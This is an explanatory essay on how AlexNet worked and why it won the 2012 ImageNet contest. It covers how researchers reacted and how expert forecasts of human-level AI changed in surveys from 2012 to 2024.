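AlexNet's input is the red, green and blue values of a patch of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Its first five layers are convolutional. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image, and at each position it works like an ordinary unit whose inputs are the values beneath it. A filter with weights of +1 on its left side and −1 on its right gives a large output where a bright area meets a dark area to its right, and an output near zero on a blank wall. AlexNet's filters began as random numbers and were shaped by training, not designed by hand. After training, many first-layer filters responded to edges at particular angles and others to blobs of colour.

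Because each filter is applied across the whole image, the network doesn't have to learn what an edge looks like separately for each part of it. This also reduces the number of weights. The first layer has 96 filters with about 35,000 weights in total. It would need about 44 billion if each of its 290,400 units had its own connection to every input number.

Max pooling follows three of the convolutional layers and keeps only the largest output in each three-by-three block of positions. A small shift in the object's position therefore makes little difference. Each later layer applies its filters to the previous layer's outputs, so it can respond to combinations of simpler features.

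The last three layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The final one gives each category a score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of category i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z₁₀₀₀))

The five most probable categories are the network's guesses. The table gives each layer's size and number of weights, which is calculated from the dimensions in the paper.

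| Layer | Filters or units | Input to each | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 | 11 × 11 pixels in three colours | 35,000 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 | 5 × 5 positions | 307,000 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 | 3 × 3 positions | 885,000 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 | 3 × 3 positions | 664,000 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 | 3 × 3 positions | 443,000 |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 | everything in layer 5, after pooling | 37.8 million |
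| 7, fully connected | 4,096 | everything in layer 6 | 16.8 million |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 | everything in layer 7 | 4.1 million |

The convolutional layers hold less than 4% of the roughly 60 million weights. Yet when the team removed any one of the middle layers, the network's first guess was wrong about two percentage points more often. Each layer held so few weights that the loss probably came from the reduced depth. Bengio and LeCun had argued for depth in 2007 using the artificial example of parity, and this result added evidence from real photographs.

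### What made such a large network trainable

The first obstacle was speed. Units in older networks usually passed their totals through an S-shaped function such as tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. At an input of 3 its slope is only about 0.01. Backpropagation multiplies by this slope, so hardly any of the correction gets through to the earlier layers. AlexNet used rectified linear units instead:

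f(x) = max(0, x)

A rectified linear unit has a slope of 1 for every positive input. In a test on a smaller set of images, a four-layer network with these units reached the same training error six times faster than one with tanh units. Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked rectified linear units as the most important unusual feature of their design, because without them the team could not have experimented with such large networks.

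They trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards sold for video games. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half the filters on each and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and covered the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times. The two-card network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many filters in most convolutional layers.

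A network of this size can also memorise its training photographs, which is called overfitting. Choosing one label out of 1,000 conveys about 10 bits of information, so the labels supplied about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. The team used two main methods to reduce overfitting.

One technique was data augmentation, which means making altered copies of the training images. The researchers shrank each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cut patches of 224 by 224 from random positions and flipped some of them left to right. This gave 2,048 possible versions of each photograph, all very similar. They also varied the colour and brightness, which reduced the error rate of the network's first guess by more than one percentage point. During testing, the network averaged its predictions over ten patches of each photograph, which lowered the top-5 error on the 2010 photographs from 18.3%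 to 17.0%.

The other defence against overfitting was dropout. For every training image, the program switched off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half. Because any of the other units might be off, each unit had to learn features that were useful in many different combinations. During testing, the program kept all the units on and halved their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

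The paper gives no error rate for the network without dropout or without the random patches. It reports only that overfitting was "substantial" in both cases, and that without the patches the team would have needed much smaller networks. It does give figures for two lesser techniques: adjusting each unit's output according to its neighbours' activity lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points, and letting the pooling blocks overlap lowered it by 0.3.

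The second card, the ten test patches and these two techniques together cut top-5 error by about 4 points, if their measured effects simply add up. AlexNet beat the best published result on the 2010 photographs by 8.7 points. More than half of that lead must therefore come from the basic design, a deep convolutional network trained on over a million images, and from the methods that kept it from overfitting.

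### New ideas or a larger network?

LeCun had developed convolutional networks more than twenty years earlier. In 1998 he described a document-reading network with seven layers and about 60,000 weights. AlexNet had eight layers and a thousand times as many weights. Understanding AI finds few differences in architecture between AlexNet and LeCun's networks of the 1990s. Both used convolution and learned by backpropagation.

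The network also used newer techniques. Hinton and a colleague had proposed rectified linear units for another kind of network in 2010, and his group had introduced dropout only months before the contest. Training on the graphics cards was hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor, where the same run might have taken years.

Every team had the same photographs, so these alone were not enough to win, but they allowed a large network to outperform hand-designed features. In the prologue to a 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that deep networks had disappointed people in the 1980s because they needed far more labelled data and computing power. This was hindsight, but the original paper had already predicted better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics cards] and bigger datasets".

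The experiments don't fully separate the effects of the network's size from those of the new ideas. Training a network as large as AlexNet with the older units would have been too slow, so the team did not do it. But at least for photographs, a method from the 1980s had mainly needed more data and computing power, along with a few changes that let it use them.

### One task, learned from labels

Krizhevsky and colleagues described their network to the contest workshop as "entirely supervised", meaning it learned only from labelled images. Google's experiment with YouTube videos a few months earlier and the deep belief networks in Legg's plan had both relied on learning without labels. The Toronto team left out this kind of learning to keep their experiments simple, but still expected it to help. AlexNet learned from roughly a thousand labelled images per category, so its success did not show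 that a machine could learn to see without labels.

AlexNet still made many mistakes. Its first guess was wrong on 37.5% of the 2010 photographs. When the team trained a slightly deeper version on about 10,000 categories, the top-5 error rose to 40.9%, though the previous best was 60.9%. A person who had practised on the contest's categories later achieved a top-5 error of 5.1%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports an informal trial in which five people without practice had a median top-5 error of 19%. AlexNet had done better than that, but the task rewards knowing the names of 120 dog breeds, which is a small part of what people use vision for.

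Under the 2012 roadmap, a system was more general if engineers had to redo less of it for a new task. AlexNet was still an advance on its rivals by that standard. It needed new labelled images and more training to sort other kinds of picture, but nobody had to design new features. This flexibility applied only to tasks with a still image as the input and a list of labels as the output. In 2009 Legg had wanted a substitute for the cortex that was hierarchical, temporal and generative. AlexNet was hierarchical, but it could not follow a sequence of events or generate images.

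## How surprising was the 2012 result, and to whom?

People could be surprised by how far AlexNet lowered the error rate, by the fact that a neural network had done it, or by how quickly the method then spread to other problems. Someone who already believed in neural networks might have been unsurprised that one won but still startled by how fast other researchers adopted the method.

### How far ahead of the trend was AlexNet?

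AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares AlexNet with the progress of the two previous contests. The winning top-5 error fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, from 28.2% to 25.8%. In 2012 it fell by another 9.4 points, to 16.4%. The comparison is:

years ahead of trend = (improvement in 2012 / improvement in 2011) − 1

Dividing 9.4 by 2.4 gives about 3.9 years of progress in a single year. Subtracting the 1 year of progress that people would have expected anyway means AlexNet arrived about 3 years early.

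This assumes that errors fall in a straight line, which can't continue for long because the line would reach zero in 2022. AI Impacts points out that going from 50% to 49% should be easier than going from 2% to 1%, so it repeated the calculation on two other scales. The first is logarithmic, so every halving of the error rate counts as an equal step. The second is 1 divided by the error rate, which is the average number of photographs a program labels for each mistake it makes.

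| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Years of progress in 2012 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 3.9 | 3 |
| Halvings of the error, starting from 100% | 1.83 | 1.95 | 2.61 | 5.1 | 4 |
| Photographs per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 6.7 | 6 |

AI Impacts was looking for technologies that jumped more than ten years ahead of their trend, and AlexNet fell short on all three scales. But on the raw error rate, even a perfect program would have fallen short, because removing all 25.8 points of error would have equalled 10.75 years of progress at the trend's rate, which is 9.75 years ahead of the trend.

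A more basic problem is that two contests are too few to establish a trend. Many different curves fit two points, and AI Impacts calls the shape of this one "entirely ambiguous". The result also depends heavily on the 2010 winner's error rate. AlexNet would have been almost 7 years ahead of a straight line if that rate had been 27.0% instead of 28.2%, but less than 2 years ahead if it had been 29.4%. The organisers' changes to the categories could have made a difference of that size. The Xerox group won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8%, but its joint entry in 2012 had a rate of 27.1%, which suggests that the new categories were harder.

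Large improvements by a single team were also fairly common. Xerox cut its error by 7.8 points between 2010 and 2011, and Tokyo cut its by 9.8 points between 2011 and 2012. Both had started well behind the leaders, so part of their gain was catching up. AlexNet's improvement was about as large, but it was over the best previous score.

The winning error rate fell by about 9% in 2011, 36% in 2012, 29% in 2013 and almost half in 2014, each relative to the year before. AlexNet therefore looks more like the start of a faster trend than a one-off jump, though nobody could have told that from the scores in October 2012.

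### How vision researchers reacted

Fei-Fei Li had hoped that her dataset, ImageNet, would lead to a breakthrough, but she didn't expect it to come from a neural network. In her memoir, *The Worlds I See*, quoted by Understanding AI, she writes that she was incredulous at first and that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". After two contests with little progress, she had begun to wonder whether ImageNet had failed. She had a baby at home in California and planned to skip the workshop in Florence where the winners would speak, but she changed her mind when she saw AlexNet's score.

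The organisers sent participants the preliminary results on 8 October and held the workshop four days later (ImageNet, 2012). The programme in their slides sets aside half an hour for discussion at the end, after the Toronto talk. The Toronto team's slides, also titled *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, start with a diagram of a single artificial neuron. The team apparently did not assume that an audience of vision specialists knew the basics, although many talks begin with them anyway.

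Yann LeCun was in the audience. According to the journalist Cade Metz, he stood up afterwards and called AlexNet "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision", adding, "This is proof." He had little reason to be surprised by the method, since AlexNet was a much larger version of networks he had been building for over twenty years. In slides from July 2010, LeCun (2010) had repeated his case against support vector machines and similar methods, and complained that the machine-learning community "oscillates between defeatism and denial".

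The sceptic who remembered the joke about putting "neural networks" in a paper's title was also in Florence. He recalled that the result impressed everyone but people disagreed about how much it proved. Some asked whether the method would also work for object detection, which means finding and locating every object in a picture. Others wondered whether the success was fragile and whether other groups could repeat it, or raised the old worry about local minima. He had once told Hinton that the vision community would need to see results on the real-world datasets it used, and he liked to think this had helped inspire AlexNet. His scepticism was reasonable in that he had said what evidence would change his mind, and he changed it when he saw that evidence.

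The winners recalled stronger resistance in their 2017 prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They wrote that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore offered no insight into how to design a vision system. They also claimed that most vision researchers thought a neural network would never learn to classify objects in natural images from labelled examples alone.

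Most of these accounts date from at least four years after the contest, when the outcome was well known. Pioneers have a motive to exaggerate the opposition they faced, and a memoir is more exciting if its author goes from disbelief to amazement. But people on both sides remember the doubts, and LeCun's complaint from 2010 shows that he was aware of them at the time. Even Gary Marcus (2018), a psychologist and persistent critic of deep learning, wrote in *Deep Learning* that the approach had not been popular until papers such as AlexNet's revived it. The evidence for general scepticism is therefore strong, but exactly what people felt or said in Florence is less certain.

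### The earlier successes of neural networks

By 2012 companies were already using neural networks successfully, though for narrow tasks. LeCun (2010) listed industrial uses of convolutional networks that included reading cheques, detecting intruders at airports, and removing faces and licence plates from Google's Street View.

Speech recognition provided a stronger sign. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a network on Nvidia graphics cards to recognise speech, and the quality of the results surprised even him. He later said he had told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then emailed the company to ask for a free one, which it refused. In slides from July 2013, LeCun (2013) dated the end of the era of hand-designed features to 2011 in speech recognition and 2012 in object recognition. If he is right, speech researchers had begun to move away from them before AlexNet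 existed.

Neural networks had also won an image contest in 2011, when Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group entered a competition to identify German traffic signs. Markoff (2012) reported in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* that their program got 99.46% of about 50,000 images right. The 32 people who took the same test averaged 98.84%, making more than twice as many mistakes as the program, and the best of them scored 99.22%.

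Schmidhuber has since stressed that his group's paper on this kind of network, which he calls DanNet, reached the computer vision community in July 2012, months before the AlexNet paper. He has an obvious interest in the credit, but the Toronto team also acknowledged the connection, describing AlexNet's two-card design in their paper as somewhat similar to the "columnar" network of Cireșan and colleagues.

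These successes were easier to dismiss at the time than it now seems. Traffic signs have standard shapes and colours and are designed to be easy to tell apart. Vision researchers regarded the usual small test sets, such as handwritten digits, as toy problems, and many of them had little reason to follow work on speech, which is a different kind of data. It was fair to doubt that a method that worked on traffic signs would also distinguish 1,000 kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

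One reader of Understanding AI's article argued that the conventional wisdom had been right, because AlexNet's components didn't work well enough separately and only their combination did. This is a good defence of someone who doubted neural networks in 2005, but a weaker one of someone who doubted them in 2011. By then networks trained on graphics cards had done well on both speech and images, and ImageNet had been available for two years. The Toronto team needed a great deal of skill to combine the main components, but outsiders could have known about all of them.

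Few people had followed all of this work, and those who had often knew each other. LeCun, Hinton and Andrew Ng organised a summer school on deep learning in 2012, according to *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012), a news item from IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. Another reader of Understanding AI's article had worked for over thirty years on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit facts and rules. The reader admitted being surprised, having never thought neural networks could do more than recognise characters. How surprising people found AlexNet therefore depended a good deal on which part of AI they worked in.

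### Karpathy's forecasts

Being close to the work did not guarantee a good forecast. Andrej Karpathy, later a founding member of OpenAI, attended Hinton's class and reading groups as an undergraduate in Toronto and interned at Google's deep learning project in 2011. He then did his doctorate at Stanford, where he worked with Li. Two of his blog posts from these years record what he thought.

In April 2011 Andrej Karpathy wrote *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, about a benchmark with 50,000 small images for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten categories such as birds, cats and dogs. The best program classified about 80% of the test images correctly. It described each image using 4,000 typical patches found in the training images. With 1,600 patches it had scored 77%, so using two and a half times as many added only about three points.

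Karpathy wrote a small program to test himself on 400 images and scored about 94%. He found some of the images unfair, since they showed only part of an animal or a strange pose. He also thought the training set was too small to include examples of everything in the test. He suspected it would be hard to write a program that scored above 80%, though about 85–90% might be possible, depending on how wrong he was about the lack of data.

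In 2015 he added a note that the best programs had reached 95% and that his prediction was "way off". He had thought that accuracy might rise from 80% to 90% at best. Programs had come close to 90% within two years of his prediction. The AlexNet paper mentions a four-layer network that got 89% of the same benchmark's images right. The benchmark's training set was still the same size, so his mistake was mainly to underestimate how much a better method could learn from it. The programs had not clearly overtaken him, though, because his own score was based on only 400 images and has a margin of error of about two points either way.

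On 22 October 2012, nine days after ImageNet released the full contest results, Karpathy (2012) gave a broader judgement in his title, *The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really, really far away*. His example was a photograph of a man weighing himself while Barack Obama, standing behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale. *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) identifies the man as Obama's trip director, Marvin Nicholson, in a locker room at the University of Texas in August 2010.

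Karpathy listed what a viewer must work out to find the picture funny. Some of the people are reflections in mirrors. The man is standing on a scale, which is easier to tell from his pose than from the scale's few white pixels. Obama is behind him, where the man can't see him, and has a foot on the scale, which raises the reading. The man will be confused by the number because people care about their weight. The onlookers are laughing because they know all this and he doesn't, and it is funnier because the joker is the president.

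The pixels contain very little of this knowledge, and Karpathy didn't know how anyone could collect training data for it. He named ImageNet as an example of what researchers were testing instead, and described work in the field as specific, disconnected and only half working. He disagreed with people who argued that much more data and a few better training tricks would be enough. He thought a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world.

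The post doesn't mention the Toronto result, so it can't show what Karpathy thought of it. But his objection would still have applied, because even a perfect ImageNet program could have labelled the photograph "scale" and missed the joke. Someone could reasonably be amazed by AlexNet and still think machines were nowhere near understanding a scene.

Since about 2023, chatbots that accept images have been able to explain many visual jokes of this kind. Karpathy's photograph is no longer a fair test, because it is well known and his explanation has been online since 2012, so a model could have learned the answer from text. A new photograph with an equally complicated joke would be better evidence. Still, these chatbots learned mostly from text and images, without a body, so Karpathy was probably wrong that explaining such a scene would require one, though he was right that labelled photographs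 alone would not be enough. This progress did not persuade him that AGI had arrived. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Patel titled "AGI is still a decade away", he called early AI agents extremely impressive and said he used them daily, but complained of over-prediction in the industry.

### What the press noticed in November 2012

The New York Times ran a front-page story on deep learning six weeks after the Florence workshop, but the story did not mention AlexNet's win. John Markoff wrote about "startling gains" in vision, speech recognition and drug discovery. His examples for vision were the traffic-sign contest and Google's experiment with 16,000 processors.

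His main recent example was a contest sponsored by the drug company Merck, which a team of Hinton's students had won in October with a network that predicted which molecules were likely to make effective drugs. They had entered at the last minute and built in no specific knowledge of how molecules bind to their targets. Anthony Goldbloom, whose company Kaggle organised the contest, called the result "really breathtaking", partly because the dataset was relatively small and neural networks usually needed a very large one. That reason for surprise did not apply to AlexNet, which had over a million labelled images to learn from.

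Markoff also described a lecture in China by Richard Rashid, Microsoft's head of research. A program put Rashid's English words on a screen as he spoke, then translated them into Mandarin and played the translation in a simulation of his voice. Microsoft's new software made about 30% fewer errors than its previous models, getting one word in seven or eight wrong instead of one in four or five. Rashid said the accuracy was still far from perfect, but called this the most dramatic improvement since 1979.

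The researchers Markoff quoted were excited about the method as a whole. LeCun said that such a jump in accuracy was "very rare indeed". Hinton said the approach "scales beautifully" and that people basically just had to keep making it bigger and faster. Markoff reminded readers of earlier enthusiasm that had ended badly, but also raised the prospect of robots that could replace human workers. His story is good evidence of how things looked at the time, because he wrote it before anyone had settled on a founding moment for the deep learning boom.

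Marcus replied within days in the New Yorker with *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). He accepted the progress but thought deep learning was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He argued that it had no way to represent causal links, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms, and no obvious way to make logical inferences or use knowledge of what objects are for. It would probably also struggle, he thought, with abstract ideas like "sibling". He considered Watson the better model of a powerful system because it used techniques like deep learning as only one element in a complicated mixture.

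Marcus and Karpathy had different backgrounds but made much the same objection, that recognising things is a small part of understanding them. This accurately described the networks of 2012. It was less informative about what larger networks with other training data might do, and neither gave a date by which the missing abilities would or wouldn't arrive.

### How quickly researchers switched

Other groups repeated AlexNet's success in the 2013 contest. It attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. The test photographs were the same as in 2012, so the scores are comparable. Nine of the 18 teams in the classification task beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%, and the winner, the new company Clarifai, reached 11.7%. Oxford cut its error rate from 27.0% to 15.2% in one year, and Amsterdam from 29.6% to 14.3%. In 2014,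 36 teams entered, and almost all used convolutional networks.

Object detection was a harder test, because a program has to find objects as well as name them. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) introduced R-CNN, which selects regions of a picture that might contain an object and then runs a convolutional network on each. On the 2013 contest's detection task, it scored 31.4 out of 100 on a standard measure, against 24.3 for the next best system. Both results came after the official competition, which Amsterdam had won with 22.6, using mainly hand-designed colour measurements and a neural network to adjust the scores. Most of its rivals had used convolutional networks, with widely varying results, so teams clearly still had to work out how to apply the new method in order to win.

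Researchers also found that a network trained on ImageNet was useful for tasks it had not been trained on. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) reports an experiment that kept the learned features and retrained only the final classifier. The retrained network convincingly beat the best published scores on two older image collections, including Caltech 101, which Li had built as a student. *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) reported similar results on several tasks. In one object detection test, unchanged ImageNet features scored 46.2, about 10% better than the previous best. Further training on the new images raised the score to 53.1.

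The reuse of AlexNet's learned features was probably the most important surprise for anyone interested in general AI. In 2012, people could see AlexNet as a very good solution to one contest. Two years later, researchers could apply its features to other tasks with little redesign, which is close to the generality described in the AGI roadmap. But they had shown this only for perception, and a network that could recognise birds, bedrooms and faces still couldn't plan or reason.

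Companies moved as fast as the academics. Hinton and his two students formed a company, and Google bought it within months for $44 million. By May 2014 LeCun was running AI research at Facebook. In his keynote that month, *Convolutional Networks*, LeCun (2014) called such networks the dominant method for tasks ranging from face recognition to processing sound, and listed Google, Microsoft, IBM and Baidu among the companies that had widely deployed them over the previous two years.

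Later accounts often trace all of this to one contest. In September 2014, the University of Toronto's *The revolutionary technique that quietly changed machine vision forever* already placed the turning point for object recognition in 2012. Deep Dojo's *The Story Behind ImageNet* quotes the journalist Dave Gershgorn's view that if the AI boom could be attributed to a single event, it would be the announcement of the 2012 results. In a review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton credited AlexNet only with the method's rapid adoption "by the computer vision community". This narrower claim fits the evidence better, because speech researchers had started to switch earlier and the Merck result came in the same month as AlexNet's.

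## Did forecasts of human-level AI move after 2012?

Müller and Bostrom began their survey in November 2012, a month after the Florence workshop, which makes it the best record of what people expected just after the contest. They were not trying to measure AlexNet's effect. Their form is dated September 2012, before the contest results came out, and has no question about recent progress.

The survey went to about 550 people in four groups, one after another. The first group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did no technical work, and many distrusted claims of easy progress. The second had come to Oxford in December 2012 for AGI-12 or the accompanying meeting on the risks of AGI. The third was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors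 in AI. The dates are each group's medians for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a machine able to do most human professions.

| Group | Asked in | Answers | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | April 2013 | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
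| 100 most-cited authors | May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined 50% date of 2040 is earlier than the dates for three of the four groups, because the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers and pulled the total towards its own date. The average of the four groups' medians is 2047. In its table of surveys, AI Impacts mistakenly lists the combined figures of 2022, 2040 and 2075 as those of the most-cited authors. The mistake matters because this group was the closest to mainstream AI research, and its 50% date was 2050, ten years later than the table shows.

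Before giving dates, respondents chose which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. This question was meant to make them think about what HLMI would take. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 47.9%. Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine many abilities in one system, like OpenCog) and algorithms from neuroscience each got 42.0%, artificial neural networks 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. AlexNet had just combined the last three, but respondents didn't single them out. Almost a third also chose the option for a method that nobody had yet thought of.

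Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches respondents chose and the dates they gave. Those who believed in neural networks did not expect HLMI noticeably sooner than the others. AlexNet could therefore have won many people over to neural networks without changing their timelines.

Some of the answers look careless. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven answered "never" when asked for the year by which human-level AI would be 50% likely. Unless many of the 30 left the dates blank, most of them gave a year for something they had also said was unreachable.

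Sceptics may also have refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, replied that the questionnaire was biased and that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not answered and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from Thessaloniki expected it later. Three answers are too few to show whether sceptics stayed away, especially since the firmest refusers are the least likely to answer a reminder.

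### The AGI conferences of 2009 and 2012

The closest before-and-after comparison comes from surveys at the AGI conferences, which at face value suggest that the deep learning breakthrough made no difference to forecasts. In 2009, the median participant gave a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040. In December 2012, the median participant gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by the same year. The median date for a 10% chance moved from 2020 to 2022, and the date for a 90% chance moved from 2075 to 2065.

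HLMI was a harder task than the Turing test, however, since Müller and Bostrom thought that a machine meeting their definition would very likely pass a classic Turing test as well. Giving the same date for it was therefore a slightly more optimistic forecast. The 2009 group had given 2045 for Nobel-quality research, which most professions don't require. If they would have placed HLMI between the Turing test and Nobel-quality research, the shift was at most five years.

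The result depends on the baseline. James Barrat and Ben Goertzel polled 60 people at the AGI conference in August 2011, and nearly half expected AGI before 2030, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki page that lists dated predictions. The 2012 participants look more cautious than that group. They look ten years more optimistic than respondents to the Winter Intelligence poll of January 2011, whose 50% date was 2050, though that poll asked about virtually all cognitive tasks rather than most professions.

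The samples were also too small to reveal a modest change. A rough margin of error for the difference between two medians is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × 1.25 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents, and s is the spread of their answers. The middle half of the Winter Intelligence answers covered 40 years, so s is about 30 years if the answers follow a bell curve. With 21 respondents in 2009 and 72 in 2012, the margin is about 18 years. The margin is only a guide, because real answers have a long tail of late dates and neither group was a random sample. But the AGI community could have moved its forecast by ten years without the polls showing it.

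There is also no evidence that respondents had heard of AlexNet. Few AGI researchers worked on vision, and the New York Times story on deep learning that November did not mention the contest AlexNet had won. The most-cited authors had more time to notice, since they answered seven months after the results were presented in Florence, but they still gave 2050 as the date by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. Their answer shows that they were not expecting human-level AI soon, but nobody had asked them the same question before, so we can't tell whether they had changed their minds.

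### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

In 2016, surveys began to include the people who had adopted deep learning. AI Impacts and several academics surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and published the results in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The survey raised the standard for HLMI to machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2061, later than any group in Müller and Bostrom's survey had predicted.

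Experts in two smaller polls from about the same time also gave late dates. In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence, an intellect far beyond people's in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% later, and 25% never. Early in 2017 Toby Walsh, an AI professor, asked when computers would do human professions as well as people, a definition close to Müller and Bostrom's. The 200 AI experts gave a 50% chance of this by 2061, the 101 robotics experts by 2065, and more than 500 readers of a news website, most of them presumably not experts, by 2039.

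Four years of successes with deep learning had therefore not led specialists to forecast early dates, though they had apparently drawn some lessons about what drives progress. Respondents to the 2016 survey estimated how much less AI would have advanced over the previous decade under various conditions. The median estimate was 50% less if computing costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, and the same if algorithms had progressed half as much. It was 40% less with half as much work on training data and 30% less with half as much researcher effort. Between 59 and 71 people answered each question. They gave hardware as much credit as ideas, whereas many participants at AGI-09 had thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people.

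AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The table also includes a 2019 survey by Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, which is less comparable because it used its own definition.

| Survey | Participants | Response rate | 50% date | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 296 | 20% | 2059 | 40 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
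| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts calculated these dates by fitting a curve through each person's three answers, averaging all the curves and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. This date can differ from the group's middle answer. If three researchers see a 90%, a 40% and a 20% chance of HLMI by 2050, the average is 50%. The group's date is therefore 2050, although two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer.

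Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reported the first repeat in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace 2022). She wrote that the expected wait had shortened by about eight years since 2016. Six of those years had passed, so the forecast date had moved only about two years earlier, to 2059. The later paper gives 2060 instead, which reduces the shift to about one year.

AI Impacts ran the next round in October 2023, after what it called "an eventful fourteen months" in which OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, 13 years earlier than in 2022, and a 10% chance by 2027. In the latest round, the 50% date moved another five years earlier. It has now moved 19 years earlier since 2016, with 17 or 18 of those years coming after the summer of 2022.

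The results of that latest round appeared in September 2026, 21 months after the data were collected, so they can't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 answers and kept 1,580 after removing those from people invited by mistake. The organisers thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at such venues.

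The surveys did not follow the same people from year to year, so some of the change could come from newcomers with different views, or from sceptics losing interest in answering as the response rate halved. But neither is likely to have moved the forecast by 13 years in 14 months, when it had barely moved in the previous six years.

### How the question moves the answer

In 2016 AI Impacts also tested whether the wording of the question affected forecasts. It asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing, and asked others for the chance of HLMI within fixed periods. Consistent beliefs would produce matching answers, but the first group put a 50% chance 40 years away, while the second gave only a 30% chance within 40 years. Most of the other jobs and tasks in the survey showed the same pattern.

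Asking some respondents when machines could take over particular jobs, and then when they could take over all occupations, had a much larger effect. The table compares the medians from these questions with those for HLMI. One group of respondents gave years and another gave chances.

| What machines can do better and more cheaply | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
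| A truck driver's job | 10 | 75% |
| A surgeon's job | 30 | 20% |
| An AI researcher's job | 50 | 1% |
| Every occupation | 90 | 0.01% |
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 | 10% |

The bottom row is inconsistent with the rows above it. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people can also do every job, including AI research. Yet respondents expected HLMI 10 years before the automation of AI research and 50 years before the automation of all occupations. The HLMI question also produced a probability of success within 20 years a thousand times higher than the occupations question did.

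Perhaps a list of real jobs makes respondents think of practical obstacles, while "every task" sounds more abstract, but the organisers don't claim to know. The inconsistency has shrunk over time but is still large. The 50% date for automating all occupations was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the latest one, so the gap between the answers to the two questions fell from 104 years to 69 and then 56. Both dates moved earlier in each new survey, which suggests that researchers became more optimistic after 2022, even if the dates themselves are unreliable.

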